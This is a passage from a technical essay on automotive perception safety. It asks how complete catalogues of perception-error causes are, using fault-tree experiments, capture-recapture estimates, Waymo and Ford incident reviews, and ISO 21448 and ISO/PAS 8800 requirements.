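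A student who noticed that branches were missing from the pruned chart would have moved their share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and for professional car mechanics. The last column shows the total share that people with the full chart assigned to "other" and to the branches missing from the pruned chart.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share that "other" should have had |
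|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the chart left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, the students' share for "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points. It rose by 6.2, so they noticed about 16% of what was missing. The students with the other pruned chart noticed about 28%.

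Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics noticed 15.5 of 38.1 points, or 41%, more than twice the students' share on the same chart. They still overlooked more than half. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully correct for the missing branches.

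In a second study, people who saw a pruned chart also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A team with a short catalogue might conclude that its detector is safer than it is. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, but adding detail had only a small effect. If the same holds for perception, a taxonomy with three headings for labels and one for sensors will make labels look more important than a single heading would.

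Taxonomies of perception error also have missing branches. The seven sources have no heading for evaluation, and the Bosch list has none for scenes and sensors. A reviewer who checks either list for omissions will probably underestimate how much is missing. An "other" row is unlikely to help much, since the students had one. It would be better to have reviewers write down the causes they can think of before they see the catalogue.

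The students may have assumed that whoever drew the chart had included the main causes, which would be sensible if that person knew them. The people who draw up a taxonomy for perception do not know the main causes either, so their readers should not make the same assumption. The participants in the experiment estimated shares and did not search for causes, so a taxonomy could still help people search even if it makes them too confident in the result.

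### Why experts find completeness hard to judge

*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) explains why an expert's opinion that a list is complete deserves little weight. Experts become good at recognising patterns by seeing many similar problems and learning the right answers. An expert could learn to recognise an incomplete fault tree by working on many trees and later finding out what each had left out. Hardly anyone has had such training with catalogues of perception error, because the field is young and nobody can supply the correct answers.

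Strigini thinks that experts can be fairly reliable at finding familiar kinds of flaws and that systematic analysis can help with unfamiliar ones, but that such analysis fails if its starting assumptions leave something out. In a derivation, for example, an analyst can conscientiously answer all 28 questions about the seven sources of uncertainty and still overlook leakage, which lies outside the diagram. Strigini admits that the literature he chose favours a pessimistic view of human judgement and that psychologists disagree about how bad it is.

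Collected catalogues also have the problem that they depend on memory. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people estimated how many Americans die of various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. Dramatic events are easier to remember, so engineers in a discussion may likewise mention a spectacular failure on a test track before a labelling guide that has been slightly wrong for two years. This is a reason to expect gaps in collected catalogues, but nobody has measured their size.

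Asking experts to estimate the number of missing concerns is also risky. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time.

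### Estimating what two teams both missed

Biologists have a way of estimating how many fish live in a lake without catching all of them. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture–recapture, and it works for concerns as well as for fish. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ concerns, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

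N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two teams examine the same detector separately. One finds 40 concerns and the other 30, with 20 in common. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's concerns, so it has presumably found about two thirds of all concerns. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten are still missing.

This estimate is rough even if everything goes well. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5, so the total could plausibly be between 50 and 70, and the number of missing concerns between 0 and 20.

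It also assumes that the teams work independently. Suppose instead that both use the same taxonomy and still find 40 and 30 concerns, but now have 25 in common.

| | Separate methods | Shared taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns in common | 20 | 25 |
| Found by at least one team | 50 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 48 |
| Estimated number missing | 10 | 3 |

The estimated number of missing concerns has fallen from ten to three, although nobody has learned anything new and the two teams have found five fewer concerns between them. The standard error has also fallen, to a little over 2, so the result looks more reassuring and more precise.

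The person who compares the lists can produce the same effect. One team might write "few riders at night" and the other "too little variety in the night recordings". A strict judge would count these as two concerns and a generous judge as one. A generous judge who finds five more matches than the strict one raises the overlap from 20 to 25 and lowers the estimate from 60 to 48, although the lists have not changed.

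The formula goes wrong even for independent teams if some concerns are much easier to find than others. Imagine a detector with 100 real concerns. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 obscure ones. On average, each team then finds 35 + 5 = 40 concerns, and the overlap is

50 × 0.7² + 50 × 0.1² = 25.

The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. The teams have found 55 concerns, so they would believe that nine are missing, but 45 are actually missing. They would make this error because they both found the obvious concerns and mistook that agreement for evidence that few others exist.

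If the teams look in different places, the formula instead overestimates the total. Suppose one team examines cameras and street scenes while the other examines data and networks, and each finds 30 concerns, with three in common. The formula gives a total of 300, which implies that 243 are missing, but most of that 243 is due to the division of labour. A capture–recapture estimate based on the CV-HAZOP checklist and the Bosch list would have this flaw because their scopes hardly overlap.

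Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning that catalogues are incomplete. If two similar teams list few of the same concerns, they should keep looking. If their lists nearly match, they may have found nearly everything or missed the same concerns. The method is a poor way to compare derived and collected catalogues, because teams that derive their catalogues answer the same questions about the same diagram. Their catalogues will therefore tend to overlap more and appear to miss less, whether or not they do.

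### Testing the catalogues on incidents

Accidents and recalls supply causes that did not come from either kind of catalogue. Many of these causes lie in planning, which a catalogue of perception concerns does not have to cover, so an evaluator must separate planning causes from perception causes before scoring the catalogues.

The crash in Tempe had causes in both perception and planning. The perception software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian. Her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, but the system detected her several seconds before impact, so poor visibility did not keep it from reacting. According to the NTSB, the planning software was not allowed to make an emergency stop just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid. The wrong prediction of her path falls between perception and planning, because the system based it partly on its changing classifications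 of her.

Tempe is an imperfect test, because the crash happened six months before Czarnecki and Salay published their sources of uncertainty, and they may have had it in mind. The crash also involved a cause that any experienced team should have thought of. On the median next to the crash site, a decorative brick surface looked like a footpath, and signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The signs suggest that people were known to cross there.

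In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the Ford driver's distraction. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* lists two contributing factors: BlueCruise did not detect the car ahead, and the automatic emergency braking did not respond to it. Ford told Skores that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, 2026). If so, the failure to detect a stopped car looks like a functional insufficiency.

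Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has recalled its software several times. The company described three of these recalls in filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA):

- **School buses (December 2025).** Cars stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the software thought it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. This began after an update changed how it predicted what other road users would do. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.
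- **Flooded roads (May 2026).** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on.
- **Freeway construction zones (July 2026).** According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them on six occasions in April. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo gives two possible reasons for the May events: the cars did not recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

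In November 2026, Waymo announced two further recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one followed a collision at an intersection. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

| Incident | Perception cause | Planning cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian | It could not brake just to soften the crash |
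| San Antonio | The system did not detect a stopped car | None reported |
| School buses | None reported | The car moved off to avoid blocking another vehicle |
| Flooded road | None reported | The car slowed down but did not stop |
| Construction zones | The cars did not recognise closure signs | The cars may have given priority to other hazards |
| Traffic officer | Something hid the officer | None reported |

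This leaves four perception causes to compare with the catalogues. The case of the woman with the bicycle fits concept definitions (F1) or development coverage (F2) in the seven sources, and coverage of the ODD in the Bosch list. The closure signs also fit both catalogues, as a gap in the data or a change on the road. The undetected Honda could fit almost any entry. The training data may have included too few stopped cars (F2), or the sensors may have had too little range (F4) for a car that needs more than 80 metres to stop from 70 mph when braking at 6 m/s². Only the hidden officer distinguishes the catalogues, because occlusion belongs to F3 but has no entry of its own in the Bosch list.

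The sources therefore lead by one cause, which is practically no evidence that they miss less. If the catalogues were equally good, a cause that fits only one of them would be equally likely to fit either. Five such causes would then all favour the same catalogue with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.3%, which is still compatible with chance. For six, the probability would be 3.1%. If only one perception cause in four separates the catalogues, as here, it would take about 24 perception causes to get six that do, and all six would have to favour the same catalogue.

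The officer's case may not clearly favour the derived catalogue. A human driver who briefly loses sight of a traffic officer remembers the last signal. If the car did not retain it, the more important cause was in tracking or planning, and better perception of the officer would have been only one possible remedy.

A deeper problem is that these findings mostly describe the system's wrong output but not its cause. The cars failed "to recognize the construction zone", and the reason could have been the training data, the labels or the cameras. NHTSA's form has a field for describing the cause, but Waymo left it blank in all three filings. A catalogue entry about careless labelling could therefore be correct and still never be confirmed by a recall.

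The official findings may also change. All the affected cars had the new software for construction zones by the end of June 2026, but another recall in November covered closed freeway lanes. NHTSA is also investigating whether the software update for school buses failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In both cases, the first account of the cause may have been incomplete.

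### How to run a fair experiment

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by planting, say, 30 flaws in a project that includes a working detector and its labelling guide, datasets and test reports. For example, they could remove a rule from the guide, put images from the same drive in both the training and test data, or lengthen the camera's exposure at night. Teams would then get the project files and a fixed amount of time to list their concerns. Because the researchers know which flaws they planted, they can calculate the share each team found.

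The choice of flaws matters most. If the researchers used F1 to F7 to come up with the flaws, the teams with those seven sources would have an unfair advantage. The flaws should come from the error records of past projects and be selected by people who do not work with either catalogue. Leakage and unsuitable metrics would then be as likely to be selected as hidden pedestrians.

There should be three kinds of team:

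- teams with the perception diagram and the 28 questions
- teams with a published list, such as the fourteen concerns, and permission to add to it
- teams with only their own experience

The researchers would assign engineers to these conditions at random after balancing the teams for experience. All teams should get the same amount of training time. Otherwise the structured teams might do better simply because they had more time to think about safety. The teams with no method could spend that time studying the project.

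Judges then decide which entries match which flaws. They should not know which method a team used, so somebody has to rewrite the entries in a common format and remove giveaways such as "F5". An entry should count only if it would lead an engineer to the flaw, as "the guide does not cover riders who have stopped" would but "labelling uncertainty" would not. Two judges should agree on how finely to divide the concerns before they see any lists, then score everything separately and report how well their scores agree. They should also count the entries that match no planted flaw, although some of these may describe real flaws.

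The experiment would have to be fairly large. Each team produces one list, so what counts is the number of teams, not the number of people. Suppose the share of flaws found varies between teams with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two methods. They need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 / 10)² = 22.6,

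or 23 teams for each method. With three methods and three people in a team, that makes 207 engineers. If the true difference were 20 points, six or seven teams for each method would be enough. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so a small pilot study would be a sensible start.

The researchers should also score pairs of teams, because a company that can afford two teams needs to know whether both should derive their catalogues or one should work from experience. In the capture–recapture example, the teams with separate methods found 50 concerns between them and the teams with the shared taxonomy found 45, although each team found the same number in both cases. So even if derivation scores best when teams are compared individually, a second team might add more by working from experience.

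Planted flaws can only represent causes that somebody already knows about, however the study is designed. To include causes nobody has thought of, the researchers could keep the lists and compare them with the errors the detector makes during a year of driving. Investigators would have to trace each error to its cause without seeing the lists.

A cheaper version needs no teams. People who maintain catalogues could publish dated copies, and independent judges could score each new accident report or recall against the copies that existed at the time. Nobody could then add an entry after the event and believe it had always been there. Collecting enough cases might take years, and companies would have to publish why their cars failed to recognise something, not just that they did.

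## Causes the sources miss, and how to keep the catalogue up to date

A team can carefully answer all 28 questions about the seven sources and still miss a cause of error. Two causes may be harmless separately but dangerous together. A cause may lie outside the diagram of perception, or the diagram may describe a kind of system that the company no longer builds.

### When two harmless causes combine

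Seven sources give 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and an analyst who reviews one source at a time has no reason to look at any of them. Suppose a workshop replaces a car's windscreen and recalibrates the camera behind it. The camera sets its exposure automatically to reach a target brightness, and the recalibration raises that target by a fifth, which is within tolerance. Some days later the car drives towards a low sun while a pedestrian crosses ahead. The camera records brightness from 0 to 100, and anything brighter than 100 comes out as 100. With invented values, the result is:

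| | Background | Pedestrian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light, old setting | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Ordinary light, new setting | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Low sun, old setting | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Low sun, new setting | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the values should be 114 and 102, but the camera records both as 100, so the pedestrian disappears from the image. Someone reviewing the scene (F3) would test low sun with the development camera and find no problem, while someone reviewing the sensor (F4) would test the new setting in ordinary light and find that contrast had improved.

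A team can measure such an effect if it tests all four combinations. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians normally, 2% in low sun, 1.5% with the new setting and 20% with both. The part due to the combination is

20 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 17.5 percentage points.

The interaction between low sun and the new setting would be hard to detect from the overall miss rate. If 5% of driving is in low sun and, independently, 10% of cars have the new setting, both conditions apply to only 0.5% of driving. The overall miss rate is then 1.19%, compared with 1.10% if the two effects added up.

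Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore estimate reliability separately for each combination of conditions. Rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight situations, for example. Their method also tracks how little is known about each one. With n observations, the uncertainty is

u = W / (n + W),

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two (safe and unsafe). With 10,000 observations of the detector as a whole, u is 0.02%. About 50 of those would combine low sun with the new setting, so u for that situation is 3.8%, and with no observations it would be 100%. When Herd and colleagues tried the method on an object detector and a public driving dataset, it exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

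The team still has to choose the conditions by which it divides its data. If it uses only weather and light, each situation will include cars with both old and new camera settings, but the method assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant.

Fault trees offer another way to find combinations, because an "and" gate marks causes that do harm only together. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses them for a car that parks itself. It also trains a decision tree on simulations to find the limits of safe operation. In some of the resulting rules, the limit depends on the car's speed when the sun is above a certain angle, and on the car's lights when the sun is lower. An engineer needs to check the rules, though, because some conflict. For a car going faster than about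 57 km/h with little rain, one published rule puts the car outside its ODD and another puts it inside.

Reviewing the 21 pairs of sources would also miss combinations within a single source. The scooter catalogue's twelve concerns form 66 pairs, five of which share a source. One such pair is the thin steering column and the long exposure at night, both under F4. At 30 metres the column is less than two pixels wide, and if the scooter is crossing at 20 km/h, the column blurs across nearly four more pixels during the long exposure.

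There are also 35 ways to choose three sources, so nobody can study every combination in depth. It makes sense to start with causes that affect the same quantity, such as low sun and the exposure setting, which both affect contrast, and then to study pairs in which one cause disables the protection against the other. For example, a shortage of night-time riders in the training data is more dangerous if the test data have the same shortage, because the test was supposed to reveal it.

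### Causes outside the diagram

Leakage between training and test data is a cause of misplaced trust that lies outside the diagram. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) considers a wider range of causes, including software tools, organisations, attackers and governance. Its organisational causes include unclear escalation paths and incomplete classification of incidents, which affect whether anybody notices and contains a technical failure. Suppose annotators realise that the labelling guide is unclear about scooters but have nobody to tell. F1 covers the guide and F5 covers the labels, but neither covers the lack of a way to report problems, which will leave other flaws uncorrected too.

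Analysts can also overlook a whole component because of its safety rating. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the lowest rating, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that some people take a QM rating to mean that a component cannot endanger anyone.

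Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The ISO 26262 analysis gives this hazard a QM rating, partly because the driver remains responsible. In the ISO 21448 analysis, the hazard could cause severe injury, although drivers could normally control it. Its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, so the risk needs further assessment. A team that stopped at the QM rating would never have drawn a diagram for this software, so even a good list of sources would not have helped.

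### How newer systems change the sources

Czarnecki and Salay's diagram assumes that people define a concept, label examples of it and train a network to find more. Many systems developed in 2025 and 2026 work differently.

In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from huge numbers of unlabelled images, for instance by filling in parts that the developers have hidden. The developers then train it further on a smaller labelled set. Wrong labels affect only the second stage, but there are two datasets to examine. The unlabelled dataset may come from another company and have weaknesses that the buyer cannot trace. It may also contain the buyer's test images, and no rule for splitting the labelled data would prevent this leakage.

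An end-to-end driving system plans a path directly from sensor readings, usually after learning from recordings of human drivers. Some of these systems also output boxes around pedestrians, but others do not represent pedestrians explicitly. The human driver's actions take the place of labels, and they can also be wrong or misleading. For example, if a driver braked for a child the cameras did not capture, the recording shows braking for no visible reason.

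End-to-end systems also add a loop, because the car's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and, once in a thousand decisions, steers slightly differently from any driver in the recordings. If these deviations are independent, the chance of at least one in a minute is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 45%.

Each deviation can put the car in a position the recordings do not cover, where its next decision is more likely to be wrong. Testing on labelled still images cannot reveal this problem.

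A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. Developers can tell it in words what to look for, so the wording becomes part of the concept. "Mark every pedestrian" and "mark everyone who might step into the road" may produce different results for a person standing on the kerb beside a scooter. Some models also output driving commands. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with one of these, SimLingo.

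| Source | Self-supervised pretraining | End-to-end driving | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Concept | Matters in the labelled stage | "Good driving" may replace "pedestrian" | The prompt helps to define the concept |
| F2 Development coverage | Two datasets to check | Manoeuvres matter as well as scenes | The training data may be too large or too secret to inspect |
| F3 Scene | Unchanged | Unchanged | Writing in the scene may mislead the model |
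| F4 Sensor | The first dataset may come from other cameras | Unchanged | Shrinking the image to fit the model may lose detail |
| F5 Labels | Affect only the second stage | Drivers' actions replace labels | Captions and written answers replace many labels |
| F6 Model | Inherits weaknesses from the first stage | Perception and planning errors are hard to separate | May describe things that are not there |
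| F7 Operation | Compare with both datasets | The car's actions change what it meets | Someone may reword the prompt after testing |

Scene and sensor uncertainty change the least, because a van hides a pedestrian no matter how the network was trained. Coverage and operation still apply, but with a wider meaning. Concepts and labels change the most, and model uncertainty becomes so broad that it needs dividing. For an end-to-end car without boxes, the team would have to rewrite five of the twelve scooter concerns (those under F1, F5 and F6). The other seven would remain, although the resulting error would be a bad path instead of a wrong label.

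The diagram also needs an arrow from the car's actions back to the scene, and a place for whatever comes from outside the project, such as a pretrained model or a prompt. Evaluation was already missing, and it matters more when nobody can inspect what the network has perceived. The four guide words still work on these parts. For example, asking what could have "changed" in a pretrained model might reveal that the supplier has replaced it with a new version.

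### Deciding when to change the catalogue

An "other" category makes little difference as a heading on a chart, as the car mechanics' estimates showed. It is more useful for recording actual events that fit no other category, as long as somebody regularly reads the entries.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing failures of clinical AI by describing each one's trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. It treats these classifications as provisional. Reviewers can start with free-form notes on each case and group them once patterns recur.

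Separating the trigger from the mechanism also helps decide how much of a perception catalogue to change. If a detector misses someone on a monowheel because the training data contained none, the trigger is new but the mechanism is familiar, so changing one entry is enough. If it misses someone because an engineer reworded a prompt, the mechanism is new too, and the taxonomy may have no category for it.

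The following rules are a suggestion:

| What happened | What to change |
|---|---|
| An error matches a concern, and its rate is within the limit | Only the count |
| An error matches a concern, but the rate is too high or the countermeasure failed | The entry and its countermeasure |
| An error matches a source but no concern | Add a concern, and find out why the questions did not lead to it |
| Two known concerns caused an error together | Add an entry for the combination, and test both conditions at once |
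| An error matches no source | Record it under "other", and change the taxonomy if the mechanism recurs or the harm was severe |
| The developers plan a new sensor, architecture or way of learning | Redraw the diagram and repeat the questions before release |

Applying these rules requires knowing the cause of each error. Burton recommends working backwards from failures found during validation to their causes, and the same approach works for failures on the road. It takes more effort than recording only that the car failed to recognise something, which is roughly the level of detail in the recall filings.

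Changing the taxonomy also makes old and new figures hard to compare. If a team moves drivers' actions from "labels" to their own category in June, label problems will appear to decline in the second half of the year. The team should keep dated versions of the taxonomy and re-sort earlier events under the new headings.

A formula by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much remains to be found. The probability that the next error has a cause not yet seen is about

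(causes seen exactly once) / (all errors so far).

If a team has traced 200 errors and 14 of the causes have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next error has a new cause is 14 / 200 = 7%. This estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it is of little use for a new city or a new network. It also leaves out every error that nobody noticed.

### Unfamiliar inputs and field monitoring

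Software that recognises unfamiliar inputs might seem to solve the problem of missing causes, because it can raise an alarm about something nobody listed. The trouble is that unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the software flags 90% of these frames and 1% of ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is

0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.9%.

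At ten frames a second, a car would produce about 360 false alarms an hour and three genuine ones. That is far too many for the car to brake at every alarm, though engineers could still use the alarms to choose which images to examine. The software will also miss errors on inputs that look familiar. For example, a network trained on consistently wrong labels will repeat the labelling mistake on ordinary images.

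Monitoring in the field can cover more than the images. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, advises using the assumptions in the safety argument to choose what to monitor. For example, if a camera needs a minimum level of light, the system should measure the light. Every monitor then has a purpose, but this approach misses any assumption that nobody has written down.

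Abbaspour and colleagues give a detailed example for the software that recognises motorways. Every ten minutes, the car checks its camera's reprojection error, the distance between where a known point should appear in the image and where it does. If the error exceeds two pixels, the car recalibrates the camera or relies on other sensors. A second check compares the car's estimated position with the map over 30 seconds, because the separate checks could miss a slow drift.

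These checks would not have caught the recalibrated camera's problem in low sun. The camera's geometry was correct and only its exposure had changed, so the reprojection error would have stayed small. An image brightness monitor might have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to consider exposure.

A detector that misses a pedestrian usually leaves no record of the miss, so the company needs ways to find errors without relying on the detector, such as looking for moments when the radar and camera disagree or a driver brakes hard. People should also review a random sample of ordinary driving, because errors that affect every sensor alike would otherwise remain hidden.

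### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

ISO 21448 deals with gaps in knowledge mainly through scenarios. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, developers must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. One part of the standard covers the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Another covers operation after release, including which topics to observe and how to evaluate and resolve issues.

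Showing that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare takes a lot of driving. If a fleet drives for n hours and meets none, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours, they need about three million hours without such a scenario. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days. If the developers replace the network during that time, the earlier hours count only to the extent that the new network behaves like the old one.

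Unknown scenarios are also different from unknown causes, much as data coverage is different from catalogue coverage. A team could make good progress on unknown scenarios and still have an incomplete catalogue of causes.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, says more about causes. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars and proposes a causal model of where their functional insufficiencies come from. According to Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, these causes fall into three groups:

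- problems with the data
- problems with the design, such as how developers optimised the model
- gaps in the requirements

UL Solutions, a safety testing company, gives an example of how the groups connect. An incomplete specification leaves a certain kind of animal out of the training data, and the model then overlooks or misclassifies that animal when it appears on the road.

The three groups correspond roughly to the sources inside the development process. Gaps in the requirements include vague concepts (F1), data problems include coverage and labels (F2 and F5), and design problems concern the model (F6). Hidden pedestrians and weak cameras have no group, probably because the specification, like the Bosch list, is about the AI component, and ISO 21448 covers the rest of the system. An annex lists twelve properties, including robustness, explainability and distributional shift over time,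 that can prompt a team to look for further requirements.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how the specification connects causes with requirements. Each refined safety requirement must trace back either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from the wider system, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. In the example, a detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If it reached only 80% in low sun, the developers would have to report this to the people responsible for the whole vehicle, who could restrict where or when the car drives.

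The specification calls for field data and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument after release. Mickle and Nelson add that a team must be able to update its dataset requirements when somebody discovers a new safety-relevant scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues note that a modified AI system needs approval again before it returns to the road. These duties suit a catalogue that changes, but they do not test whether it is complete.

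ISO (2024) concedes in the introduction to its specification that the document cannot set detailed requirements, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and says that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person. ISO had listed the specification for revision by February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

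### From missing causes to confidence in the safety argument

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd explain how a missing cause weakens a safety argument. They examine three assertions that developers make in such an argument: that its context is valid, that its evidence is sound, and that its conclusions follow. For each one, developers should give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why these doubts are small enough to accept.

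They also distinguish levels of uncertainty, following the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in a test on 20,000 independent examples.

| Level | What is uncertain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian |
| 2 | The precision of the estimate | The true rate could be about 0.2 points higher or lower |
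| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | The test may contain no recalibrated cameras |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the system works | Nobody may know that recalibration matters |

Four times as many test images would halve the margin of error at level 2 but would not reduce the uncertainty at level 4. Burton and Herd equate severe uncertainty at level 4 with unknown unknowns, or ontological uncertainty, and hold that it cannot be managed from the system's own perspective. They conclude that a convincing argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as numbers, and that developers must keep refining the argument after release.

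The safety argument should include the catalogue's completeness as a separate claim. The argument "we have dealt with every concern, so the detector is safe" assumes, without saying so, that the catalogue contains every concern that matters. Once this assumption is explicit, the developers have to justify it, and a new kind of error on the road counts as evidence against it.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in such arguments and propose extensions to conventional safety assurance. They expect that combining these extensions in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* develops a related formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities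 and causal links so that engineers can trace a hazard through it.

A causal model can support a claim of completeness better than a list can, because data can contradict it. In the low-sun example, let L be the light, E the exposure setting, C the contrast, D the distance to the pedestrian and M whether the detector misses the person. The model might be

C = g(L, E) and M = f(C, D, U),

where U stands for everything else and is assumed to be unrelated to the other causes. The combination of light and exposure is now visible, because both feed into contrast. The model also makes a prediction: among pedestrians at the same distance and with the same contrast, the miss rate should not depend on which workshop serviced the car. If it is 3% for one workshop's cars and 1% for all others, and the difference is too large to be chance, the model lacks a cause.

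This works only for things that somebody has recorded. If nobody logs the workshop, the missing cause stays inside U, the mathematical form of the "other" category. An article from the University of York raises the same difficulty about world models, namely how anyone can know whether such a model is adequate for safety assurance. A causal model can therefore support only the limited claim that, within this model and for these measured conditions, the data show no sign of a missing cause. Nobody has tested whether catalogues based on such models miss less in practice.

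### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor has no way to confirm that a catalogue contains every cause, but can find out how the team looked for causes and whether it would notice a missing one. The following evidence would help:

- **The current diagram.** It should show the system that the company is about to release, including pretrained models and prompts. A diagram with a box for labels is a bad sign if the network learned from drivers' actions.
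- **The unanswered questions.** The team should have recorded which of its questions led to no concern, and why.
- **The combinations it tested.** The team should be able to explain how it chose them and show results for both conditions together.
- **Results by situation.** These should include the number of independent examples in each situation, and the situations with none.
- **The "other" entries.** If thousands of hours of driving have produced none, the team may be forcing new errors into old categories.
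- **The assumption of completeness.** The safety argument should state it, along with what the company will do if it proves false.
- **The history of changes.** Dated versions should show which events led to a new entry and which led to a new category.

The assessor should also pick a recent error on the road, preferably one the company did not suggest, and follow it through the records. The company should be able to show how it noticed the error, how engineers traced the cause, and which catalogue entry they changed or why they changed none. If the records stop at "the detector missed a pedestrian", the company is counting errors without using them to improve the catalogue.
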